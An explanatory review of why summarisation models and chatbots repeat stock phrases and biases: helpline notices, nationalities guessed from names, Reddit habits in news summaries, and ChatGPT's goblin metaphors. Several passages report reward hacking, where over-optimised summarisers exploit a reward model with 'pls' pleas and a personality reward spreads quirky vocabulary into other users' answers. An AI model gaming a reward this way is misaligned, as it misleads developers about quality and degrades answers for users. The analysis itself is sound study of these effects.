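Software enforces a minimum length by setting the probability of the token that ends the summary to zero until the summary is long enough. Suppose that after the fifth sentence about chess, the model gives stopping a probability of 98%, "For" (the first word of a contact notice) 0.5%, and hundreds of other words the remaining 1.5%. The notice would almost never appear without the minimum, but blocking the end token raises the probability of "For" to 25% (0.5 / 2), which probably makes it the most likely next word.

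The user had turned sampling off, so the model was using beam search. This adds to the effect because beam search favours fixed wording, for the reason that Yoshida and colleagues gave. If each of the 30 tokens after the first word of a helpline notice has a probability of 99%, the whole notice is about 74% as likely as its first word. A new sentence about chess could continue in many ways, and if its next 30 tokens average 50%, the whole sentence is about a billionth as likely as its first word. This could explain why the same notice appeared in thousands of summaries.

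Another default setting, which stops the model from using any sequence of three tokens twice, probably explains the garbled repeats. Once the model has written "For confidential support", it can't write the phrase again, and the medicines summary continues with "For confidential. support". The summary also contains "theNational", which counts as a different token because the space is missing.

British newspapers often print helpline details with stories about suicide, and a notice with both British and American numbers would suit the Daily Mail's website, which has many readers in both countries. Some of these notices probably ended up in the training summaries, but no one in the thread reported searching the data for them. They are a simpler explanation than data poisoning, which came up when one user wondered whether someone had planted harmful text in the pre-training data.

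The 250-token minimum can't be the whole cause, because Parker's team used the default of 56 and still saw web addresses and invitations. Even 56 tokens would have been too many for the robot's 13-word greeting, but Parker's Reddit posts were long enough to give the model plenty to summarise. The model therefore seems to add contact details sometimes even when it has enough text, and much more often when it has to fill space. Summarising the same texts with minimums of 56 and 250 tokens and counting the notices would test this.

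### Stock phrases in the wrong kind of text

Salkar and colleagues studied the problem by fine-tuning three models (BART, T5 and Pegasus) separately on each of five datasets and testing every version on all five. They looked for sequences of four or more words that appeared in at least two summaries by the same system. On CNN/Daily Mail, 69% of human summaries contained such a sequence, compared with 96% of summaries by BART trained on that dataset.

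Much of this repetition is harmless, since news stories of the same kind share phrases. The clearest faults appeared when a model summarised a different kind of text from its training data. A BART model trained on scientific papers wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 news summaries, including one about a man accused of killing a schoolgirl. A Pegasus model trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, opened summaries of Reddit posts with the title of a BBC series of letters from African journalists. In its summary of a post about having to take business writing classes for a finance degree, a named columnist "reflects on his time at the University of Cape Town".

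These counts are better evidence than the helpline reports because the researchers kept the training and test data fixed and counted the phrases across whole test sets. The rates are also much lower (143 in 11,490 is about 1.2%) than the "almost all" reported by the helpline user. The forced minimum length could explain much of that difference.

Length alone does not explain the repetition. When Salkar and colleagues capped BART's output, its average CNN/Daily Mail summary shrank from 103 words to 37, but its excess repetition compared with human writers, measured on a logarithmic scale and adjusted for length, fell only from 1.79 to 1.60.

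They also conclude that models generally repeat themselves more on unfamiliar text. Their statistical test supports a weaker claim, that repetition depends on the combination of training and test data. Models trained on summaries of medical trials, for example, repeated themselves more on other medical trials than on BBC news. Stock phrases are easier to notice in summaries of unfamiliar text, even when they are no more common there.

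Some of the repeated phrases are hard to trace. "Click here for all the latest transfer news" appeared in 73 summaries by a Pegasus model trained and tested on CNN/Daily Mail, but the researchers found it in neither the training nor the test set. It may have come from pre-training, or the model may have assembled it from similar phrases.

### Tracing a word to a stage of training

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, developed a test for this, which doesn't require training a new model. At each point in a summary, they take the words written so far and compare three predictions of the next one:

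- the full summariser's prediction, with the article
- the same summariser's prediction, without the article
- the prediction of the language model before fine-tuning, also without the article

If the summariser predicts the same word with and without the article, it didn't need the article to choose that word. If the model predicted a different word before fine-tuning, the summariser's word probably came from fine-tuning.

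Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token the model knows. Xu and Durrett compare two such lists, P and Q, using the L1 distance, which adds up the differences:

D(P, Q) = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have no tokens in common.

In one BBC article, the prime minister speaks at a rally before an election for mayor of London. The summary begins "David", and the full summariser gives "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 as the next word. Without the article, it gives "Cameron" only 0.01, a difference of 0.98. The probabilities of all the other words add up to 0.01 with the article and 0.99 without it, which adds at least another 0.98, so the total distance is at least 1.96, close to the maximum. The model before fine-tuning also gives "Cameron" 0.01, so neither version could have predicted the word without the article. When Xu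 and Durrett showed the summariser just the word "minister" from the article, with a little surrounding text, the probability rose to 0.90.

Other words give different patterns:

| Next word | Before fine-tuning, no article | Summariser, no article | Summariser, with article | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cameron" after "David" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Article |
| "Khan" after "Sadiq" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | General knowledge of language and names |
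| "match" after "man of the" | 0.99 | at most 0.01 | 0.99 | Pre-training |
| "from" after "letters", in many cases | Low | High | High | Fine-tuning |

A word counts as coming from fine-tuning if the distance between the summariser's predictions with and without the article is at most 0.5, and the distance between its predictions with the article and those of the model before fine-tuning is at least 1.5. In a BART model trained on the BBC summaries, 2.1% of word choices met both conditions. About 70% depended on the article, and 17.6% were words that all three predictions agreed on, such as "of" or the "Obama" after "Barack".

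Many of the fine-tuning cases came from one phrase, "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens 0.5% of the BBC training summaries, or about 1,000. Across the BBC training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% in CNN/Daily Mail. For all the word pairs in the fine-tuning group, the second word followed the first an average of 16.2% of the time in the BBC data and 6.0% in CNN/Daily Mail. These differences are good evidence that the test picks out the habits of one news outlet.

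Most of these habits are less noticeable than a series title. Almost a third of the words in the group were auxiliary verbs, such as the "have" in "Four people have been arrested", a typical opening for a BBC summary. A developer who wants BBC-style summaries would be happy with such openings. The 2.1% therefore measures how often fine-tuning determined a word, and only some of those words are faults.

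The test is also artificial, because it runs the summariser without an article although it always received one in training. As a check, Xu and Durrett fine-tuned another model to write summaries with no article at all, and its top predicted word matched the summariser's in 55% of cases. They considered this reassuring, partly because they expected most of the disagreements to involve words that depend on the article.

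The study included *bart-large-cnn*, but it used ordinary news articles and did not examine the helpline notice. Finding out why the notice begins would require testing its first word, "For". Once a summary contains "For confidential support call the", any model that has learned the notice is likely to complete it, so testing "Samaritans" would reveal little about why it began.

The "Cameron" example shows another limit of the test, which attributes the word to the article even though the excerpt refers only to "the prime minister". The model apparently linked that phrase to a name it had learned in training, correctly in this case.

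### Nationalities guessed from names

Such links can also be wrong. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that summarisers sometimes infer people's nationality from their names and contradict the article. In one example, the input described Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, but a BART model trained on the BBC summaries called him "one of South Korea's best-known writers".

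To measure this, the researchers took the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, covering 15 nationalities. They replaced each person's name with one associated with another country and changed nothing else. In one case, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara. In the text he was still from France and a five-time French 100 metres champion, but in the summary he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

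The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. BART did this in 27.1% of cases with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. Pegasus did so much less often, in 4.6% of cases with Asian names. It copied about eight tokens at a time from the article, compared with two for BART, which gave it fewer chances to add facts.

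Ladhak and colleagues then looked for the source of the error in the models before fine-tuning. They gave each model sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of ___". BART filled in the expected country for 71% of Asian names and 14% of names from the Americas. Countries that BART matched to names more often also tended to have more errors in the summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation remained strong when they fine-tuned BART on CNN/Daily Mail or The New York Times instead, although the errors became much rarer.

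This suggests that pre-training supplies the association and fine-tuning affects how often it appears in a summary. The BBC summaries often include facts missing from the article, so a model trained on them may learn to add background details. If the name suggests Japan, the added detail may be a birthplace in Tokyo. The association isn't necessarily a stereotype, since some names are easier to link to a country. Ladhak and colleagues point out that Vietnamese is closely tied to one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania.

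The evidence that pre-training is the source is still a correlation across 15 countries, and other kinds of bias may behave differently. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues studied two classification tasks and found that biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the unequal results. Reducing bias in the model before fine-tuning did little to help.

Ladhak and colleagues also tried limiting which parameters they trained on the BBC data, as in the freezing and adapter experiments above. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a wrongly inferred nationality.

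| Parameters trained | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Adapters | 2.1 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Last decoder layer only | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Adapters roughly halved the errors and lowered the ROUGE score (here based on the longest matching sequence) by only 1.3 points. Training only the last layer reduced errors further, but lowered the score by 3.8 points and made the model copy more. The researchers conclude that these methods reduce the number of errors without changing which groups they affect. However, training only the last layer widened the relative gap between groups, which the overall error rate does not show. Errors were nearly four times as common for Asian names as for European names, compared with about twice as common after full fine-tuning.

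### Tests on later models

In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) repeated the name test with BART and Flan-T5, whose developers had also trained it to follow many kinds of instructions. After fine-tuning on the BBC summaries, BART gave a wrong nationality in 5.6% of cases and Flan-T5 in 0.8%. Both did worst on Asian names, with error rates of 13.4% and 2.4%. Flan-T5 may have made fewer errors because of its instruction training, or it may just copy more from the source text, as Pegasus did.

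Their remedy changes the training procedure. During training, Gupta and colleagues take the numbers that the encoder produces for an article, e, and shift them slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error:

e′ = e + ε × sign(∂L/∂e)

Here L is the error and ε sets the size of the shift. The model then has to produce the same reference summary from the shifted numbers, which should make it less sensitive to small changes in the input, such as a different name. This reduced BART's rate of wrong nationalities from 5.6% to 1.8%, but also lowered its single-word ROUGE score from 43.5 to 40.0. Flan-T5's rate barely changed, from 0.76% to 0.72%. The method relies on a separate encoder, so Gupta and colleagues left it to future work to adapt the method to decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots.

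Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, did include a chat model, Llama 2, along with BART and Pegasus. They changed the names, pronouns and titles in 683 news articles to make people read as male or female, producing 13,660 versions. A person's apparent gender had almost no effect on whether the summary mentioned them. The bias they found was mostly in what the models made up. As with the nationalities, a name could prompt a model to add a false detail. When an article mentioned a Melissa Levin, a BART model trained on the BBC summaries called her the company's first female executive, which the article did not say.

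Llama 2 dates from 2023, so none of these summary tests covers a current chat model. The nearest recent evidence comes from *NameBERT* (2026), which tests GPT-4o on 1,041 factual questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o got only 33.6% of them right, but the nationalities suggested by its wrong answers followed roughly the same distribution as those of the correct ones. It did not, for instance, tend to replace Japanese names with English ones. Ladhak found a different kind of error, in which the model writes the wrong nationality even though the text gives the right one.

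## Summarisers trained on Reddit and tested on news

Parker and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained summarisers only on Reddit posts. Two other studies trained models on Reddit and tested them on news articles, which is closer to what a general summariser has to do. OpenAI published the first in 2020 and reported that its models, which are small by current standards, summarised news almost as well as people did. The second, from 2026, found a much larger gap between Reddit and news, and its most effective remedy introduced its own stock phrases.

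### OpenAI's filtered posts

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169. They removed comments and nearly 20,000 duplicates, and kept only posts from 29 subreddits that the general public could understand. They also dropped posts longer than 512 tokens, posts on topics such as suicide and graphic sex, and follow-up posts whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update".

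The team then removed summaries that began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", contained too much profanity, or fell outside a range of 24 to 48 tokens. The length limit was mainly meant to make comparisons fairer, because raters tend to prefer longer summaries.

These rules remove some platform language. For example, the list of subreddits leaves out r/wallstreetbets, and the filters catch swearing and edit notes. But the rules don't remove requests for advice, and r/relationships supplies 54% of the remaining posts.

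The team fine-tuned models on these TL;DRs and then collected 64,832 human judgements of which of two summaries was better. From the judgements they trained a reward model, which gives any summary a score. Finally, they adjusted the summariser to maximise

R = r − β × log(π / π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the summariser now gives the summary, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this last stage. The second term penalises the summariser for moving away from its starting point, because the reward model's scores might become meaningless if it moved too far. Since the starting point was a model fine-tuned on TL;DRs, the penalty also keeps the summariser close to their style.

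Raters scored the summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 7. All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, with examples in its prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| Model fine-tuned on TL;DRs | 4.41 | 127 |
| The same, after preference training | 5.25 | 175 |
| Model fine-tuned on news highlights | 5.40 | 300 |
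| Human-written highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The preference-trained model scored close to the human highlights with summaries about half as long. The model trained only to imitate TL;DRs scored slightly below the pre-trained one, so the improvement did not come from imitation.

The human highlights were also a weak standard for comparison, because raters preferred the article's first three sentences. In 20 articles where this preference was strong, the researchers found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. News sites often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline.

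OpenAI concluded in its announcement that the models had learned something general about summarising and were "not specific to Reddit posts". That is a reasonable reading of the scores for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. But nobody counted forum phrases in the news summaries, so the study's only evidence about platform language is a few printed examples. In three Reddit examples, the larger preference-trained model ends every summary with a question to the reader, as do two of the three human TL;DRs. In two news examples, its summaries contain no questions and no "I".

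Two summaries are too few to rule out occasional forum language, but several things might keep it out of this model's news summaries. The model's pre-training data included plenty of news. Its Reddit inputs began with the subreddit name and post title, while its news inputs did not, which gave it an extra clue to the source. It also copied heavily, and about 51% of the word pairs in its news summaries matched the article in order. The researchers always took the model's most likely next word, which can hide a habit the model has learned.

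### The reward model's liking for questions

The reward models provide better evidence of a forum habit. Stiennon and colleagues took human summaries from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher in about 66% of cases, and the larger one did so in about 25%. Both models also tended to give longer summaries higher scores, so the added length may explain part of this. Still, training a summariser with the smaller model would often have rewarded it for adding the question.

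In another experiment, the team trained a summariser to score highly on the reward model and let it move much further from its starting point. The quality of its summaries first rose and then collapsed. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to take up gymnastics says that he "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and ends by asking for a change of "policy pls". All eight printed examples contain "pls", and most ask for help in some form, although none of the human summaries of those posts contains the word. The reward model gave high scores to this exaggerated version of a forum plea.

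OpenAI's final models stayed much closer to their starting point and show nothing like this. Still, the result means preference training can strengthen platform language as well as remove it, depending on what the judges reward and how hard the developers optimise. The over-optimised examples all summarise Reddit posts, so it is unknown whether pleas for help would also have appeared in the model's summaries of news articles.

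### How far Reddit training carries over

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared many more ways of training in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They started with versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B that had no post-training, and used LoRA adapters for all the training. The Reddit data included about 92,000 of OpenAI's human preference judgements, and the news data was 287,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles with their highlights.

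The judge, GPT-5-nano, was given an article with the human reference and the trained model's summary in random order, and chose the summary that better covered the important points without irrelevant detail. The win rate is the share of cases in which it chose the trained model's summary. The table shows the results for Llama after fine-tuning, before any preference training.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
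|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| Reddit | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| Reddit and news | 61.56% | 57.31% | 4.25 |
| News | 66.20% | 54.90% | 11.30 |

Training on Reddit more than doubled the win rate on news, so the model clearly learned something about summarising. Mixing in news data raised the win rate on news by another 21 points without lowering the win rate on Reddit. The result from mixing is the study's most useful for someone building a general summariser, though it applies to developers who already have examples of the target text.

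The gap is harder to interpret. Llama had a larger gap before it trained on any TL;DRs, so Reddit training didn't create it. The news articles are more than twice as long as the posts, and the two sets of reference summaries differ in quality and length. The win rates also aren't adjusted for length, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that a model trained on TL;DRs writes short news summaries. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from learning how long a news summary should be.

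It is also odd that the model trained only on news did better on Reddit than the model trained on Reddit. Evidently a summariser can get a high win rate on Reddit posts without writing like a Reddit user. The judge compared each summary with a user's hastily written TL;DR, and may have preferred tidier prose.

### DPO and GRPO

The researchers then compared several methods of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred summary, y₁, and a rejected one, y₂. It calculates

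Δ = β × [log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂))]

and adjusts the model to reduce −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ). As before, π is a summary's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability at the start. Δ grows when the preferred summary gains probability relative to the rejected one.

At the start, Δ is 0 and σ(Δ) is 50%. With the study's β of 0.1, raising σ(Δ) to 90% requires the preferred summary's probability, relative to the rejected one's, to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A 30-token summary reaches that factor if each token's relative probability slightly more than doubles. Because the required increase is so large, DPO keeps pushing in the same direction for a long time.

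DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred summaries from the rejected ones. If the preferred summaries contain more requests for advice, DPO will make such requests more common. If both sets contain about the same number, the effects should largely cancel, and the requests will stay about as common as they were after fine-tuning.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works from summaries that the model writes during training. For each post, the model writes several, and a reward model scores them. Each summary's advantage is

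Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four summaries score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the advantages are −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the fourth summary more likely and the first two less likely, and the model then writes a new batch. As in OpenAI's method, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

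After fine-tuning and preference training on Reddit alone, Llama's gap between Reddit and news was 31.78 points with DPO and 3.79 with GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. DPO trains repeatedly on the same Reddit preference pairs and reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred summaries, so the model specialises. GRPO's examples change as the model changes, so training doesn't keep repeating a fixed set of Reddit cues.

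The explanation is plausible, but the separate scores make GRPO look less impressive.

| Training on Reddit | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |

DPO and GRPO are almost tied on news. DPO has a bigger gap between its Reddit and news results because it did far better on Reddit, which isn't a fault in a general summariser. The researchers trained DPO at ten times GRPO's learning rate, which could account for some of its specialisation. PPO, the older method that OpenAI used, had a negative gap, with win rates of 59.69% on news and 44.30% on Reddit, because it had become worse at summarising Reddit posts. The researchers attribute this decline partly to forgetting.

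A small gap is weak evidence that a model has kept Reddit's language out of its news summaries, because the model could use forum phrases everywhere and still have a small gap if the judge doesn't penalise them.

### Training order and a second model

The researchers also tried fine-tuning Llama on Reddit and news in turn. They report that news should come first.

| Fine-tuning | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
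|---|---|---|
| News only | 66.20% | 54.90% |
| News, then Reddit | 67.23% | 56.40% |
| Reddit only | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| Reddit, then news | 61.00% | 35.22% |

Their explanation is that early training on news gives the model a stable foundation in the target style, while late training on news disrupts the summarising skill it has learned from Reddit. But in both orders, the result is within about 1.5 points of training on the first source alone, so the second stage seems to have had little effect. This is strange, because fine-tuning usually favours the most recent data. The figures would fit that pattern if the labels for the two orders had been swapped. A developer should repeat the test before relying on this advice.

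A related result suggests that an extra round of Reddit fine-tuning can help when DPO follows. A model fine-tuned on news and then trained with DPO on Reddit had a win rate of 56.82% on news. Adding Reddit fine-tuning between the two steps raised that to 65.56%, and raised the Reddit win rate from 67.83% to 91.88%. Fine-tuning on a mix of the two sources before DPO gave a slightly higher win rate on news, 68.50%.

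OLMo-3-7B showed much weaker effects. Fine-tuning on Reddit raised its gap from 2.64 points to 4.05, and adding news data reduced it to 1.10. But the model's win rate on news was around 40% in every case, so there was little improvement to explain.

When preference training used only Reddit data, the ranking of the two methods reversed, and OLMo's gap was about 1 point with DPO and 8.30 with GRPO. DPO's gap was 20.88 after mixed fine-tuning and 30.60 after news fine-tuning, but the model's win rates on news still rose, to 66.90% and 60.40% respectively. The advice to choose GRPO for its small gap therefore depends on one model and one direction of transfer.

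### The article discusses

The remedy with the best scores was to train on summaries written by a larger model. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the "teacher", to write three summaries of each news article. In fine-tuning, the smaller model learned to reproduce these summaries. DPO always treated the teacher's summary as preferred and the human highlights as rejected, which pushed the model away from how journalists summarise.

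Fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.37%, compared with 57.31% for the mixture of human-written data. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the teacher's summaries worked equally well, at 83.68%. OLMo's win rate rose to about 71%.

To find out whether the gain came from the teacher's skill or from the news articles, the researchers had the same teacher summarise Reddit posts instead. A model fine-tuned on those summaries had a win rate of only 44.15% on news. That is 8 points better than training on the original TL;DRs, but 39 points worse than training on the teacher's news summaries. Most of the gain therefore depended on using news articles.

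But the smaller model also picked up the teacher's phrasing. Many of its summaries open with "The article discusses", continue with what the author argues or describes, and end with what the article recommends. The researchers found this template in about 10% of its summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with about 0.2% of both the human references and the Reddit-trained model's summaries.

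The study includes summaries of three articles, on food trends, a Greek island and football. The teacher-trained model's summaries of all three follow the template. If only 10% of its summaries did so overall, three chosen at random would all follow the template about once in a thousand times, so either the researchers chose clear cases or their exact search missed many variants.

The Reddit-trained model's versions are livelier. They say that some food fads are worth a try and "others are bonkers", and tell readers to "ask yourself" whether they can stick with one. Karouzos and colleagues consider this a distinct editorial voice that the other model has lost. It could also reflect the style of an advice forum, or wording from the article, which gave readers a dietitian's advice. We can't tell which from the example without the article's text.

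The judge missed the template because it looks at one article at a time. "The article discusses the latest food trends" is a good opening on its own, and the repetition is noticeable only across many summaries. The judge also favoured the teacher's writing in general. It preferred the teacher's summary to the human reference in 96.5% of 200 news pairs, so a model that imitated the teacher was bound to do well.

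The researchers also measured diversity by having each model summarise the same article 16 times. The score, based on how much the summaries differed in meaning, fell from 0.46 for the Reddit fine-tuned model to 0.07 for the teacher-trained one. Low diversity isn't necessarily bad here, because most users would be happy to get the same facts each time. The score also doesn't measure the template, which is a similarity between summaries of different articles. Counting repeated phrases across a whole test set, as Salkar and colleagues did, checks for that more directly.

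### An engineer's answer about turkey

When the same study tested engineer-trained models on a cooking forum, they carried over the voice of their training data rather than a particular phrase. One cook asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour or stop the dripping fat from smoking. The engineer-trained model produced an explanation that they protect the meat, soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. A model also fine-tuned on cooking answers produced one about stock and gravy.

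After DPO, the engineer-trained model had a win rate of 61.45% with the ordinary judge and 57.62% with the second judge, whose standard was a professional cook's manner.

The drop is only partial evidence that the first judge missed a mismatch in style. A model fine-tuned only on cooking answers, with none from the engineers' forum, lost almost as much under the second judge, falling from 64.94% to 61.45%. The second judge may have been giving lower scores to casual Reddit answers from any forum. The turkey example is also mild, since the cook's question had already mentioned smoking fat.

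Human volunteers checked the ordinary judge on this question-answering task and agreed with it 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. The study includes no such check for the summaries, where the template went unnoticed.

### Which part of the text gets summarised

A mismatch between training and target text also affects which parts of a document a summariser uses. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the source. They divided every source text into ten roughly equal segments and recorded how often summaries drew on each one. A model has "position bias" if its pattern differs from that of the human summaries.

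They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting needed to turn one pattern into the other. Suppose human summaries draw 60% of their sentences from the first segment and 40% from the last, while a model draws everything from the first. Matching the humans would mean moving 40% of the model's sentences nine segments, an average shift of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 segments.

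Human summaries in CNN/Daily Mail draw mostly on the opening of the article, while those in Kim's Reddit data draw fairly evenly on the whole post. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned BART and Pegasus separately on these two datasets and two others, then tested each version on all four. Position bias was low when the training and test data matched and high when they didn't, though the paper shows this in charts without giving the values. A Reddit-trained summariser would presumably take too little from the opening of a news story.

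Position bias is even harder to see than a stray forum phrase, and ROUGE doesn't reliably reveal it. Among the models tested without fine-tuning, those with more position bias had lower ROUGE scores on Reddit but higher ones on the BBC's one-sentence summaries.

### Genre, outlet and topic

Moving from Reddit to news changes several aspects of the text at once. In *DomainSum*, Yuan and Zhang (2024) tried to separate these changes by defining three levels of shift. A genre shift is between kinds of text, such as news and forum posts, a style shift is between outlets in the same genre, such as CNN and Fox News, and a topic shift is between subjects at one outlet. The vocabularies of their five news outlets overlap by more than 75%, while those of different genres mostly overlap by less than 60%.

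At each level, BART and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned on one kind of text and tested on four others. The table shows the average ROUGE points lost compared with a model trained on the kind of text used in the test.

| Shift | Trained on | Tested on | BART | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit posts, medical papers, chat dialogues, how-to guides | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Style | CNN | Fox News, New York Daily News, New York Times, Washington Post | 3.4 | 2.6 |
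| Topic | CNN on soccer | CNN on crime, family, media and law | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Yuan and Zhang conclude that genre shifts are the hardest and topic shifts the easiest. BART's results show this order clearly, but Llama's averages are close together. Llama's scores also had less room to fall on some tests. On Reddit posts, for example, Llama scored only 13.31 even after training on them, compared with 20.86 for BART.

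The averages hide large differences within each level. BART lost 8.5 points going from news to Reddit and 15.9 going to chat dialogues, but only 1.3 going to medical papers, less than the 6.3 it lost between CNN and the New York Daily News. Length probably explains some of this, because the reference summaries average 23 tokens for the dialogues and 58 for CNN/Daily Mail articles. A summariser that kept to CNN/Daily Mail lengths would write far too much about a short chat, and its ROUGE score would fall even if every sentence were accurate and free of newsroom phrases.

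## A chatbot personality whose vocabulary spread to other answers

In late 2025, ChatGPT began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. Most came from an optional personality called "Nerdy", but they also appeared in answers to people who had not chosen it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training. The Reddit summarisers' habits had a different cause, but those models also learned a style in one narrow setting. In ChatGPT's case, the style spread through a general model that the public was already using.

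### Two thirds of the goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. "Goblin" was still rare after almost tripling in frequency, and the company was not especially alarmed.

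The habit of mentioning goblins became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI then compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. One of these, Nerdy, had a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

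ChatGPT's Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, Nerdy's goblin mentions had risen by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, since GPT-5.2. The other personalities still accounted for a third of all goblin mentions.

OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The uneven spread is weak evidence, because any fashionable slang might appear sooner in a playful personality's answers than in a formal one's. The training itself provided better evidence.

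### Finding the reward

ChatGPT's models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which rewards score their answers. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that goblins appear mostly in fantasy stories and fantasy stories score well. But answers with goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word itself. A stricter test would add "goblin" to an otherwise identical answer, as Stiennon's team did with "What should I do?". OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences.

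The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain why goblins appeared in other answers. To find out whether the style was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

A habit can spread to answers without the prompt and still look concentrated in answers with it. Suppose, as an invented example, that mentions of goblins rise from 2% to 20% of answers with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.5% of answers without it. Both rates have risen tenfold, but goblins are still 40 times as common with the prompt. Training would produce this pattern if it multiplied the word's probability by the same factor everywhere, which is plausible when one set of parameters produces all the answers. However, the company reports no second training run without the reward, so the evidence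 that this reward caused the spread is strong but indirect.

It is also unclear why the reward favoured goblins. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how ChatGPT had earlier tended to use "chaos gremlins" when users wrote to it casually, and suggests that this habit came from Tumblr, a blogging site whose users are fond of the word. If so, the model picked up some of Tumblr's language in pre-training and the reward amplified it. But the resemblance alone can't show where the model learned the words.

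### The feedback loop

Companies often reuse a model's answers as training examples, and OpenAI believes this helped the goblins spread. Its account runs as follows:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for fine-tuning.
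5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

Reuse can also separate a style from the prompt that produced it. Suppose 10% of the answers in a fine-tuning set come from a playful personality, and 5% of those mention goblins, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%. If the developer discards the original prompts, the model can't use them to tell the playful answers from the others. It may learn to mention goblins in about 0.59% of ordinary answers, almost six times the original 0.1%. If the same reward raises the rate again before the next round of reuse, the increases compound.

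OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also appeared suspiciously often, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company doesn't say whether the examples kept their original prompts, or how much they added to the model's habit of using these words. The evidence for direct spread during reinforcement learning is stronger because OpenAI measured that change as it happened.

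### Fixing the models

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words.

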